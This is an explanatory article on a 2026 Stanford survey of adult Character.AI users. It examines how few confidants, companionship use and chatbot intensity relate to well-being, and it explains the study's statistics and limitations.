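# Small social circles, emotional support and confiding in chatbots: which users fared worst in Stanford's August 2026 study

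## The study, its participants and how to read its results

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as personal, human-like partners, such as friends, confidants or lovers. Like ChatGPT, they run on large language models, and they can stay in character through a long conversation. Many people use them for fun, while others seek comfort. Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about how those who seek comfort fare. The social compensation hypothesis is that people with few human ties turn to other sources of connection and benefit from them. The social substitution hypothesis is that these sources displace human ties or reduce the benefits of those ties.

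Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adult users of a single service, Character.AI, about the people in their lives, their use of chatbots and how they were doing. The resulting study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* and comes from the Stanford lab of the computer scientist Diyi Yang. Yutong Zhang, a research assistant, and Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, gathered the data, according to *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the 4 August announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The institute paid for part of the research.

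Character.AI is a website and app where users create chatbots with personas and talk to them or to the many that already exist. Two former Google employees founded the company in 2021, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to a bankruptcy court filing by a group of US states, cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and the company named a buyer that plans to keep the platform running in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A Delaware court is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

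Much of the public argument about Character.AI concerns children. Several families sued after their teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves, and the company and Google agreed to settle those cases early in 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit against it. The Stanford survey has no bearing on those cases because it covers only adults, and the researchers had finished collecting data by January 2025.

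### Who took part

The researchers recruited 1,131 participants through Prolific, a website where people are paid to answer surveys and join experiments. All lived in the United States, had used Character.AI for more than a month and had experience with at least three chatbots. The sample is young, with 41.8% aged 18 to 25. Almost half (49.9%) had used the platform for over a year, 34.3% for between three months and a year, and the remaining 16% or so for one to three months. Of the participants, 237 also donated their chat histories, so that the researchers could compare what people said about their use with what they typed.

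These entry rules limit what readers can conclude from the results. People who tried Character.AI for a week and gave up, whether because it bored them or upset them, could not take part. Everyone in the sample was a user, so any difference in well-being is between groups of Character.AI users. Without a comparison group of people who don't use chatbots, the survey can't show whether Character.AI users as a whole are worse off than non-users.

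The participants may also have been lighter users than the platform's average. They reported how long they had chatted per day over the past week on a six-step scale. The mean answer was 2.75, between the steps for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes. That looks low next to the 120 minutes that Infobae reports. The two figures are hard to compare, because the larger one dates from almost two years later and is an average in minutes, which a few very heavy users can raise considerably. But if the sample does lean toward moderate users, it includes fewer people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot, and the results are weaker evidence about them.

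The age of the data also limits the study. Participants described their lives with chatbots from January 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since then. It is unknown whether a more capable companion would be associated with better or worse well-being.

### What the well-being score contains

In the questionnaire, participants reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, what they mainly used chatbots for, how large a part chatbots played in their daily lives and how easy it was to tell chatbots personal things. Later sections take these measures one at a time, and nearly every comparison is with participants' well-being scores.

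The score is the average of six statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The supplement to the article gives the wording and the results:

| What the item covers | Statement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | I am satisfied with my life. | 4.99 | 1.66 |
| Good feelings | I feel good most of the time. | 4.94 | 1.65 |
| Bad feelings (reversed) | I feel bad most of the time. | 4.57 | 1.78 |
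| Loneliness (reversed) | I feel lonely. | 4.20 | 1.87 |
| Support | There are people who give me support and encouragement. | 5.52 | 1.33 |
| Belonging | I feel a sense of belonging in my community. | 4.52 | 1.71 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The researchers reversed the scale for bad feelings and loneliness, so a person who strongly agrees with "I feel lonely" gets a 1 and a high number always means doing well. The six means average about 4.8, somewhat above the midpoint of 4. Loneliness has the lowest mean and the widest spread. Its mean of 4.20 equals 3.80 on the original scale, so the average answer was close to neutral, leaning slightly towards not being lonely.

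A lower well-being score doesn't necessarily mean more loneliness, because loneliness is only one of the six items averaged into the score. If someone becomes one point lonelier and nothing else changes, their well-being score drops by about 0.17 points. If one group scores half a point below another, its answers are worse by an average total of three points across the six items. All three points could come from life satisfaction, mood and belonging, with the two groups equally lonely.

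A group with a clearly lower well-being score is probably lonelier too, but nobody can say by how much. The score combines six items, including one on loneliness, and people who give a gloomy answer to one item tend to give gloomy answers to the rest. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this consistency, approaches 1 when items rise and fall together. It is 0.88 for the well-being score, which implies a fairly strong average correlation of roughly 0.55 between items. Zhang and colleagues ran their well-being models on the six-item average. Their supplement gives the mean, median and spread of the loneliness item, but no analysis there takes loneliness by itself as the outcome.

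The Stanford team calls the average of its six items subjective well-being, but half of those items are classed as measures of relationships in the 54-item questionnaire they come from, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving. *The Impact of School Climate on Well-Being Experience and School Engagement*, a study of high-school students, lists the inventory's items under seven headings. Loneliness, support and belonging come under "relationships", while "subjective well-being" covers only life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings. *Well-Being, Mental Health, and Study Characteristics of Medical Students*, which used the German version, divides the items the same way. Someone with hardly anyone to confide in will tend to score low on the relationship items almost by definition, so some of the link between a small circle and a low score is built into the measure.

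The full inventory also has three items for each of these topics. To keep the survey short, the researchers used only the item most closely tied to each topic as a whole. Surveys are often shortened this way, but one item gives a noisier measurement than three, and this survey measures loneliness with a single three-word statement.

### Coefficients, intervals and interactions

Most of the study's findings are regression coefficients. A regression is an equation that predicts an outcome, such as well-being, from several facts about a person. Each fact has a coefficient, which is how much the predicted outcome differs between two people who are one unit apart on that fact and the same on the others. For a yes-or-no fact, one unit is the difference between no and yes.

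An invented example shows how this works. Say a survey asks 1,000 adults to rate their sleep from 1 to 7, and also asks how many cups of coffee they drink a day and whether they work nights. The regression comes out as:

predicted sleep = 5.0 + 0.1 × cups − 0.6 × nights − 0.4 × (cups × nights)

"Nights" is 1 for people who work nights and 0 for everyone else. The intercept, 5.0, is the prediction for someone with a zero on every variable, which here means a day worker who drinks no coffee.

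The last term is an interaction, which lets the link between coffee and sleep differ between the two groups. For day workers, "nights" is 0, so the last two terms are zero and each extra cup goes with sleep that is 0.1 points better. For night workers, the slope is the main coefficient plus the interaction, 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so each extra cup goes with sleep that is 0.3 points worse. Looking only at the 0.1 would wrongly suggest that night workers who drink more coffee sleep slightly better, and taking −0.4 as their slope would overstate how much worse they sleep.

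In an equation with an interaction, the coefficient for a group is the gap between the groups when the other variable equals zero. The −0.6 therefore means that night workers who drink no coffee sleep 0.6 points worse than day workers who drink none. At three cups, the gap is 0.6 plus three times 0.4, or 1.8 points. Researchers often rescale a variable so that zero stands for the average person. Zhang and colleagues did this with the items in their intensity score, which measures how much a person uses chatbots and how far chatbots are part of their daily life. The group coefficient then gives the gap among people of average intensity.

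A survey reaches only some of the people it is about, so every coefficient is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain. For example, the interaction of −0.4 might have an interval from −0.7 to −0.1. If researchers repeated the survey many times with fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In practice, people read the interval as the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval in this example excludes zero, so the result is "statistically significant" at the usual threshold, meaning that if the true interaction were zero, a result at least this far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time.

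When an interval includes zero, there may still be a link. An interval from −0.5 to 0.3, for example, is compatible with a sizeable harm, a modest benefit or no effect, so the result is inconclusive. A significant interaction shows that the slopes of day and night workers differ. Testing whether the night workers' own slope of −0.3 differs from zero requires a separate interval for that slope.

The Stanford study's tables call the coefficients "standardized", but the printed numbers do not fit the literal meaning of that term. If every variable, including well-being, had been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient of −0.5 would stand for half a standard deviation, and the intercepts should be close to zero. In the full-sample models, the intercepts run from about 4.4 to 4.7, as expected if well-being were still in points from 1 to 7. The coefficient for age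 is 0.01, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.02. In a sample of 1,131 people, the interval around a fully standardized coefficient would be about 0.1 wide, some ten times wider than this, so age must be in years.

The researchers most likely standardized scores such as intensity but not well-being. If so, a coefficient of −0.5 means half a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale. The spread of the six items and their alpha of 0.88 imply that the well-being score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so half a point is slightly less than 0.4 standard deviations. A difference of that size between groups is noticeable, but many people in the lower group would still score above the higher group's average.

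### What a one-time survey can show

Each participant filled in the questionnaire once, so the survey can show that two things go together but not which, if either, causes the other. In the invented example, the equation would be the same whether coffee ruins the night workers' sleep, bad sleep leads them to drink more coffee to get through the shift, or a new baby at home accounts for both.

If people who use chatbots for company report lower well-being, the chatbots may be making them unhappy, unhappy people may be turning to chatbots for company, or something else, such as a divorce, may have led to both. The researchers adjusted for gender, age, relationship status and time on Character.AI, which rules out some alternatives, such as one group reporting lower well-being simply because it has more single people. But they could adjust only for what the survey asked about, and its control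 questions didn't cover income, physical health or recent bereavement. A statistical interaction shows that an association is stronger in one group than in another, but it doesn't show what causes the association in either group.

Participants answered every question in one sitting, so someone who filled in the form on a bad evening may have rated their life, their friendships and their need for a chatbot according to their mood that evening. Some of the answers would then be correlated only because the person gave them in the same mood.

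Participants gave their own views on cause and effect when asked open questions about how chatbots had changed their lives for better or worse. One wrote that the chatbots had helped with depression and loneliness and were friends to open up to. Another wrote that they had stopped making friends because of chatbots and had become very lonely. Both may be right about themselves, but neither can make the comparison a causal claim requires, because they can't know how the same months would have gone without the chatbots.

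The Stanford team says its data cannot establish cause and recommends two designs for future work that would come closer. Researchers could question the same people several times to see whether chatbot use changes before or after well-being does. They could also randomly assign people to use a chatbot for company or for some other purpose, so that the groups start out alike and any later difference is easier to attribute to the chatbot.

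## Having few people to confide in

Participants reported how many relatives and how many friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Each of the two questions had six possible answers, scored from 1 (none) to 6 (the highest number). A participant's close network size is the sum of the two scores and ranges from 2 to 12. The mean was 5.73, the median 6 and the standard deviation 1.98.

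The researchers adapted both questions from the Lubben Social Network Scale, a short questionnaire that dates from 1988 and gauges social isolation in older adults, according to Boston College's *Description of the LSNS*. On the form itself, Boston College's *LUBBEN SOCIAL NETWORK SCALE*, the possible answers are none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* has the same six answers for a matching question about chatbots, so the researchers very probably used them for people too. On that basis, the scores translate into people as follows:

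| Score | Whom the person can confide in |
|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody |
| 3 | One person |
| 4 | Two people |
| 5 | Three or four people |
| 6 | Two relatives and two friends; or one of one kind and three or four of the other; or five to eight of one kind only |
| 8 | Three or four of each; or two of one kind and five to eight of the other; or one of one kind and nine or more of the other |
| 10 | Five to eight of each; or three or four of one kind and nine or more of the other |
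| 12 | Nine or more of each |

A typical participant had about four confidants. Participants one standard deviation below the mean had about two, and those one standard deviation above it had six or more.

The score is not a simple count of confidants. Gaining a first confidant adds one point, as does going from four friends to five. The score also depends on the mix of friends and family. A person with eight close friends and no family to talk to scores 6, the same as someone with two friends and two relatives. A person with four of each scores 8. People estranged from their families therefore score low for the number of confidants they have.

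The Lubben scale's threshold for isolation does not apply to this study. On the six-question version, which runs from 0 to 30, a score below 12 signals a high risk of isolation, according to a scoring guide from the University of Miami. *Social Isolation and Loneliness among Near-Centenarians and Centenarians* explains that this means an average of fewer than two people per question. The Stanford participants averaged just under two, which would put the typical Character.AI user just below the threshold. But the full version also asks how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with each month and could call on for help. Most people probably have more monthly contacts than confidants, so a low score on the confiding questions alone is weaker evidence of isolation. Zhang and colleagues set no threshold, so a small network in their results is one that is smaller than other participants'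 networks.

### Loneliness, living alone and being single

The OECD defines loneliness as the subjective experience of being undesirably alone or having relationships that fall short of one's needs, so the number of confidants a person has doesn't determine whether they are lonely. Hall, Pennington and Holmstrom (2025), in *Lonely and connected in emerging adulthood*, asked 4,812 Americans to name up to six or seven friends. The correlation between the number of friends and loneliness was only −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. The OECD found even weaker correlations, between −0.01 and −0.04, for daily contact with family or friends across 23 European countries.

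Close network size is also partly subjective. Participants had to judge whom they felt at ease with, and someone in low spirits may count fewer people.

The study's control questions did not cover living arrangements, so it cannot show how people who live alone fared. They did cover relationship status, but the correlation between being single and close network size was only −0.11. Since 40% of the sample was single, single people scored only about 0.4 points lower on the 2-to-12 scale. The gap in loneliness is usually much wider. *Inequalities in social connections*, from the OECD, reports that 11% of single people feel lonely most or all of the time, compared with 3% of people in a relationship. Among people living alone, the figure is 14%. The correlation in the Stanford data may be weak partly because a partner adds at most one person to the count. The original Lubben form counts relatives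 by marriage as family, which would include a husband or wife, but participants had to decide for themselves where an unmarried partner belonged.

The questions don't count acquaintances, so a participant could chat every day with colleagues, neighbors and people at the gym and still score 2. A friend known only online does count if the two can talk about private matters. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) refers to participants' "offline social networks", which could wrongly suggest a count of everyone they meet in person.

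A person with plenty of friends but nobody to confide in would seem well connected by a simple count of friends, but would get the lowest possible score on the Stanford questions. Some evidence suggests that the low score is more informative. Hall and colleagues sorted their respondents into four groups. The loneliest group, 155 people, named 5.18 friends on average, almost the same as the 5.23 named by the largest group, 2,944 people who were much less lonely. The number of friends therefore would not have identified the loneliest group. The two groups differed in support: the loneliest rated their friends' support at 3.38 out of 7, and the largest group rated it at 6.05. Some contrast was inevitable because the researchers used these same measures to form the groups, and they asked about support in general, which is broader than confiding.

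The measure works less well for a person with one very close confidant. That person scores 3, one point above someone with nobody, though the first close relationship may matter more than any later one. In *A direct test of the belongingness hypothesis*, Malone, Pillow and colleagues (2026) had three samples of college students list the people very close to them and rate each relationship on seven criteria, including frequent contact, mostly pleasant interactions and mutual concern. Relationships that met all seven were called "whole". In the largest sample, of 872 students, average belonging on a seven-point scale was 5.21 for those with no whole relationship, 5.57 with one, 5.84 with two, 6.02 with three and 6.20 with four or more. The first whole relationship was associated with the largest increase, and the flattening was statistically significant in two of the three samples.

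The Lubben answers partly allow for this, because the later steps cover more people than the early ones. But the Stanford regressions fit a straight line through the scores, so they predict the same gain from a first confidant as from any later step. If the students' pattern holds for Character.AI users, the line understates how much better off people with one confidant are than people with none.

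### Well-being and the size of the circle

People with more confidants reported higher well-being, by about 0.5 points on the seven-point scale for each unit of network size. That unit must be one standard deviation, or about two points on the 2-to-12 scale, because the full-sample equations that include network size account for at most 27% of the variation in well-being. If the unit were a single point, network size alone would account for more than half.

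By this estimate, a person with two confidants (a score of 4) would report well-being about one point lower than a person with three or four close relatives and as many close friends (a score of 8). Someone with nobody to confide in would report well-being about 0.9 points below the average participant's. These gaps are large for a survey of this kind, because the standard deviation of well-being is about 1.3 points.

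The link between network size and well-being is the strongest in the study. In an equation that includes both network size and companionship, users who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots score 0.22 points lower on well-being, less than half the difference associated with one standard deviation of network size. An equation with chatbot intensity, companionship as the main purpose and the control variables accounts for 14% of the variation in well-being. Replacing companionship with network size raises this to 27%.

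The estimate is also steady, at 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) in the equation with intensity and 0.49 in the equations with either of the two survey measures of companionship. It is higher, at 0.76, among the 237 people who donated their chats, but they were self-selected, more often single and reported lower well-being than the rest. The link between confidants and well-being appears whether or not people use chatbots for companionship, although it is somewhat weaker among the most intense users.

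Part of this link comes from the overlap between the two measures, since three of the six well-being items ask about support, belonging and loneliness. If network size had no link with life satisfaction, good feelings or bad feelings, those three items would each have to differ by about one point to produce the whole half-point difference. Given the spread of answers, each would need a correlation with network size of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. In the American survey by Hall and colleagues, the number of friends had a correlation of 0.17 with perceived support and 0.25 with a sense of connection. The number of confidants should correlate more strongly than the number of friends, but probably not by that much. People with small circles were therefore probably also less satisfied with their lives and in lower spirits.

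The student samples suggest the same thing, because Malone and colleagues measured well-being separately from belonging. Their well-being measure combined scales for life satisfaction, happiness and depression, while loneliness was part of belonging. Students with one standard deviation more whole relationships scored between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations higher on well-being. The Stanford estimate, in the same units, is a little under 0.4, so the link is of similar size even when the outcome excludes belonging and loneliness. The comparison is loose, since the students were mostly about 19 and the researchers had used a pilot sample to choose the cutoffs for a whole relationship that best predicted belonging. Zhang and colleagues could settle the matter for their own data by rerunning their equations on the three non-social items, but their published results do not include this analysis.

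The finding about confidants would be unsurprising in a survey unrelated to chatbots. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, a review of large surveys and long-term studies, concludes that the number and quality of close friends and family is the best predictor of mental and physical health, and puts the ideal number of friends at five. The Stanford equations could not have identified an ideal number because they fitted straight lines, which have no peak.

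Relationship quality seems to explain why the link is much stronger here than in surveys that only count friends. In the student samples, having close relationships that failed even one of the seven criteria was associated with slightly lower belonging and well-being. Asking only about people one can talk to about private matters leaves out many of these relationships.

Low well-being may also shrink a person's social circle. *The association of social networks and depression in community-dwelling older adults*, a systematic review, includes several studies in which depression predicted a smaller network, some of them longitudinal. One found that depressive symptoms affected the number of close ties but not the size of the whole network. The Stanford study counted close ties, so some participants may have had few confidants because they were already unhappy. But this evidence comes from older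 people, and most of the Stanford sample was 35 or younger.

### Who turns to chatbots for companionship

The survey gives little support for the idea that Character.AI users have unusually few friends. According to the OECD, Europeans report an average of five close family members and four close friends, about twice the typical number in the Stanford sample. But a person can feel close to a brother without telling him anything private. In the same European data, only 57% of people said they always had someone to confide in about private fears or worries. To find out whether Character.AI users have small circles, researchers would have to ask non-users of the same age the Lubben questions.

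Within the sample, people with smaller networks were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The share choosing it falls by three percentage points for each additional standard deviation of network size (coefficient −0.03, interval −0.05 to −0.01). Overall, 11.8% of participants chose companionship. The predicted share is about 15% among people with two confidants, 12% at the average network size and 9% among people with a network score of 8.

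Even among people with nobody to confide in, only about 17% are predicted to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and the rest mainly for entertainment, information or some other purpose. Those who chose companionship as their main use had networks only about half a point smaller, on the 2-to-12 scale, than everyone else's.

The evidence for this modest link depends on how the researchers measured companionship. When they classified the words people used for their relationship with chatbots, such as "friend" or "tool", people with smaller networks were not significantly more likely to describe a companion, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.056). In the donated chats, there was no sign of a link between network size and the share of conversations about companionship (p = 0.97). The chats are a weaker test because they come from about a fifth of the sample. Network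 size did not significantly predict who donated, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, so there is no clear sign that the donors' networks biased the result.

The pattern may be so weak because feeling lonely leads people to chatbots more than having few confidants does. This would fit the year-long study that Hedrih (2026) reported on in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

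People with smaller networks also found it a little easier to tell chatbots personal things. The coefficient is −0.10, so the expected difference between a person with two confidants and a person with a score of 8 is only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Shyness alone could produce this link. Several of the disclosure statements are comparisons, such as "I feel less shy when communicating with a character chatbot." A shy person would tend to agree with that statement and to have few human confidants, whether or not chatbots had affected their friendships.

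People with few confidants did not use chatbots more intensely overall, which suggests that chatbots were not mainly filling in for missing confidants. Many participants seem to have had both people and chatbots to confide in. The intensity score includes a question about how many chatbots a person feels at ease with and can talk to about private matters. The average answer was 2.89, just under two chatbots, compared with an average of 2.87 across the matching questions about relatives and friends.

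## Turning to a chatbot for companionship or emotional support

Few people in the Stanford sample used chatbots mainly for company, but many more had friendly, romantic or consoling conversations with them. Understanding how these users fared requires distinguishing between companionship use, seeking emotional support, intensity of use and emotional reliance.

Companionship use means treating a chatbot as a companion. Seeking emotional support means turning to a chatbot for comfort or help with a personal problem. Someone might do this just once, with a chatbot they otherwise use for homework. Intensity is how much someone uses chatbots and how large a part chatbots play in their day. Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for comfort. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, do not regard reliance as a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it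 becomes compulsive, shuts out other sources of comfort or weakens a person's own judgment.

A person can seek companionship from a chatbot, seek emotional support from it or confide in it without doing the others. For example, someone may spend three hours a night on a fantasy adventure and never mention their own life. In US surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China and offered the two purposes as separate answers. Of these users, 17.1% chose emotional companionship and 33.6% chose psychological support or self-disclosure.

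The Stanford survey had no separate answer for emotional support. A participant who used a chatbot as a stand-in therapist could have called that a relationship or chosen "productivity", which covered getting assistance or information. Others may not have thought they were seeking support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that support from chatbots often comes up during another task, as when someone asks for help with an apology and ends up talking about their guilt.

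### Three measures of companionship

The simplest measure is the main purpose participants named for using chatbots. They could choose productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, curiosity, or "other", and 11.8%, or about 133 people, chose the social option. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* defines that option as either relating to a chatbot much as one would to a person, and valuing it socially, or using chatbots to get on better with other people.

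These are different activities. A shy person who rehearses small talk with a chatbot before a party fits the second half, but is using the chatbot to get closer to people. Several participants reported that kind of benefit, including one who said chatbots had made them better in awkward social situations. The answers don't show how many of the 133 had this in mind.

The question also allowed only one answer, so a person who used chatbots mostly for fun but often for company counted as an entertainment user. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users a second time and asked them to rate each purpose separately.

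As another measure of companionship, the researchers asked participants to describe their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then sorted the answers by purpose, and one answer could count towards several. 51.0% of participants gave an answer that counted as companionship. But the question offered "friend", "system", "partner" and "tool" as examples, and "friend" counted as companionship. Some people probably took a word from the list, and calling a chatbot a friend in a survey takes less commitment than naming companionship as the main reason for using it.

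Among people who named another main purpose, 46.8% still described their chatbot as a companion. The published percentages imply that about four in five of those who chose the social option did too. The remaining fifth may include some people who used chatbots to improve their human relationships.

The last measure comes from the 237 people who donated chats. A language model summarized each session in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o assigned each summary a single purpose. At least one session counted as companionship for 92.9% of donors, but that threshold is easy to meet because donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. For the comparison with well-being, the researchers used the share of each donor's sessions that counted as companionship, which is more informative.

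The 92.9% is also hard to reconcile with another result in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Among people who had not chosen companionship as their main purpose, 47.8% reportedly had at least one companionship conversation. Choosing companionship did not predict who donated, so about 12% of donors should have chosen it. Even if all of them had a companionship conversation, the share of all donors who had one would be only about 54%. Either one of the two figures is wrong or they have different denominators, so the 92.9% is best treated with caution.

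### Emotional support in the donated chats

The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify themes in the session summaries. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of donated sessions, romantic and intimate role-play in 68.0%, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one session could have several themes. It is also unclear which sessions the percentages cover, because the text applies them to all donated sessions but the chart's caption describes them as themes of companionship-related conversations.

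The support category includes some role-play. The supplement gives three randomly selected examples from the category. In one, a user talks about a difficult childhood and neglectful parents. In another, a user discusses depression with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In the third, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy and play their part in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a character speaking in a story. The summarizing model had instructions to stick to a chat's explicit content and not guess at intentions, so a fictional character's request for courage could easily count as a user seeking support.

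By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of 155 transcripts from Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, because they consisted only of role-played stories. The lines a user writes for a character may not reflect the user's own state of mind. They probably excluded some transcripts in which users found real comfort, since people can work through their own troubles in a character's voice. Still, if a similar share of the Stanford sessions was pure storytelling, the 80.3% figure overstates how often users wanted help with their own lives.

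Support-seeking seems to be far more common on Character.AI than on general-purpose chatbots. Shi and colleagues cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. Part of the difference comes from counting methods, and part from donors choosing which conversations to share.

The researchers tested whether people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, but not whether people who sought more emotional support did. The questionnaire had no item on how often participants turned to a chatbot for comfort, and none of the well-being equations includes the share of sessions with a support theme. Companionship and support overlap, because a heart-to-heart with a chatbot friend is both, but the companionship measures also include flirting, banter and chatting about the day. The results therefore cannot show that seeking comfort from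 a chatbot goes with lower well-being.

### What the intensity score measures

The researchers adapted their intensity scale from one for Facebook use. It has seven items:

| Item | Answer scale | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chatbots the person can talk to about private matters | 1 (none) to 6 (nine or more) | 2.89 |
| Time per day on Character.AI in the past week | 1 (under 10 minutes) to 6 (over 3 hours) | 2.75 |
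| Chatbots are part of everyday activity | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 4.57 |
| Proud to tell people about using chatbots | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 4.10 |
| Chatbots have become part of the daily routine | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 4.51 |
| Feels out of touch after a while without chatbots | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 3.59 |
| Would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 5.01 |

Only one item is about time spent chatting. A person who chats for 20 minutes every morning, tells all their friends about it and would hate to lose it could easily outscore someone who chats for two hours a day and is embarrassed about it. A high score therefore means that chatbots matter to someone, and such people usually, but not always, use them a lot.

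The researchers considered splitting the scale in two, with the number of chatbots and the time spent in one part and the five statements in the other. The split fitted the answers slightly better, but they kept a single score because the two parts had a correlation of 0.88 and gave much the same results.

The items on feeling out of touch and being sorry come closest to measuring emotional reliance, but they are weak evidence of it because many people would be sorry if their favorite television series ended, yet few depend on it to cope.

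### Lower well-being among companionship users

Companionship users reported lower well-being on all three measures. The table shows the coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The first two columns of numbers come from equations without an interaction, and the last column from equations with one.

| Measure of companionship | Companionship | Intensity | Interaction of the two |
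|---|---|---|---|
| Stated main purpose | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) |
| Relationship description | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.37) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
| Share of donated sessions | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) | −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.12) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) |

People who named companionship as their main purpose scored about half a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale than others who used chatbots as intensively. For those who described a companion, the gap was about a third of a point. The coefficient for the chats can't be ranked against these two because it has a different unit. Judging by the width of its interval, it gives the difference in well-being for one standard deviation in the share of companionship sessions.

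The smaller gap for the description measure makes sense, because that group is more than four times as large and includes many people who call a chatbot a friend but use it mainly for fun. If low well-being goes with using a chatbot mainly for companionship, including these people would narrow the gap.

The finding is more credible because the measures agree. The wording of the social option could explain the first result, but not the one from the chats, which doesn't depend on how people describe themselves. However, participants who donated their chats had lower well-being and lower intensity scores than those who didn't. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but that can't remove every difference between people who share their private chats and people who don't.

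The size of the gap depends on what the equation controls for. Companionship users seem to use chatbots more intensively on average, and intensity goes with higher well-being, so comparing people of equal intensity widens the gap. Controlling for network size instead of intensity shrinks the gap for stated purpose to the 0.22 points reported earlier. Companionship users' slightly smaller circles account for only about 0.1 points of that drop. Without either control, the gap would be roughly a third of a point, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

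A one-time survey can't show whether companionship with a chatbot lowers well-being or whether unhappy people are more likely to seek it.

The positive link with intensity needs equal caution. In the two equations based on survey measures, people one standard deviation higher on intensity reported well-being almost 0.3 points higher. Chatbots may improve their well-being, but cheerful, confident people may also be readier to say they are proud of a hobby, and the scale counts pride as intensity. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which would raise their intensity scores and, because four of the six well-being statements are positive, their well-being scores too.

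There was no such link among the people who donated chats. Their coefficient was −0.08, with an interval entirely below 0.27. When Zhang and colleagues followed up with 439 users about a year later, those with higher intensity at that point had lower well-being, after adjusting for both scores at the start. Like the chat donors, the people who returned had started with lower intensity and lower well-being than those who did not. The positive link may therefore come in large part from participants who answered only one survey and donated no chats.

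### Companionship at different levels of intensity

The researchers also tested whether the gap between companionship users and others changes with intensity. For stated main purpose, it does. Leaving out the control variables, the equation is:

predicted well-being = starting value + 0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × (intensity × companionship)

The equation works like the one for coffee and sleep, with intensity measured in standard deviations from the average. For other users, well-being rises by 0.30 points per standard deviation of intensity. For companionship users, the slope is practically flat, at 0.30 − 0.31, or −0.01.

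The next table shows predicted well-being relative to a user of average intensity who had some other main purpose:

| Intensity | Other users | Companionship users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.30 | −0.41 | −0.71 |

The gap in predicted scores between companionship users and other users is almost nothing when chatbots play a small part in their lives and 0.7 points when they play a large part. Nearly all of the increase comes from other users doing better, since companionship users have about the same predicted score either way. The negative association with companionship is therefore stronger among intensive users, but this doesn't mean that companionship users who chat more are worse off than those who chat less.

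The researchers propose two explanations. One is that relying heavily on a chatbot for company builds a habit of turning to it instead of people, which lowers well-being. The other is that unhappy people both seek companionship from chatbots and use them more intensively. If either were the main process, well-being should fall as companionship use grows more intense, yet the estimated line is flat. A flat line could still hide a harm that some benefit cancels out, but the survey can't separate the two.

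The flat slope is uncertain because it is based on only about 133 people. The published intervals imply a range of roughly −0.25 to +0.23, so heavier companionship use could go with somewhat lower well-being, somewhat higher well-being or no difference.

The interaction does not appear with the other measures of companionship. In the chats, the coefficient is also negative, at −0.13, but the sample is small and the interval includes zero. For relationship descriptions, the coefficient is 0.01, and its interval excludes anything close to −0.31. Sample size is a poor explanation for this result, because the groups are nearly equal in size and the estimate is precise. Among people who describe a chatbot as a friend or partner, well-being rises with intensity just as it does among everyone else.

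The pattern may be specific to people who use chatbots mainly for companionship, since a chatbot plausibly fills a different role for them than for someone who plays adventure games with a "friend". It could also be due to chance. Of three tests of the same idea, only the one based on stated purpose gave a significant result (p = 0.014), which would just survive the usual correction for three tests. The pattern would be much more convincing if it also appeared in a second sample.

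### Comfort and dependence

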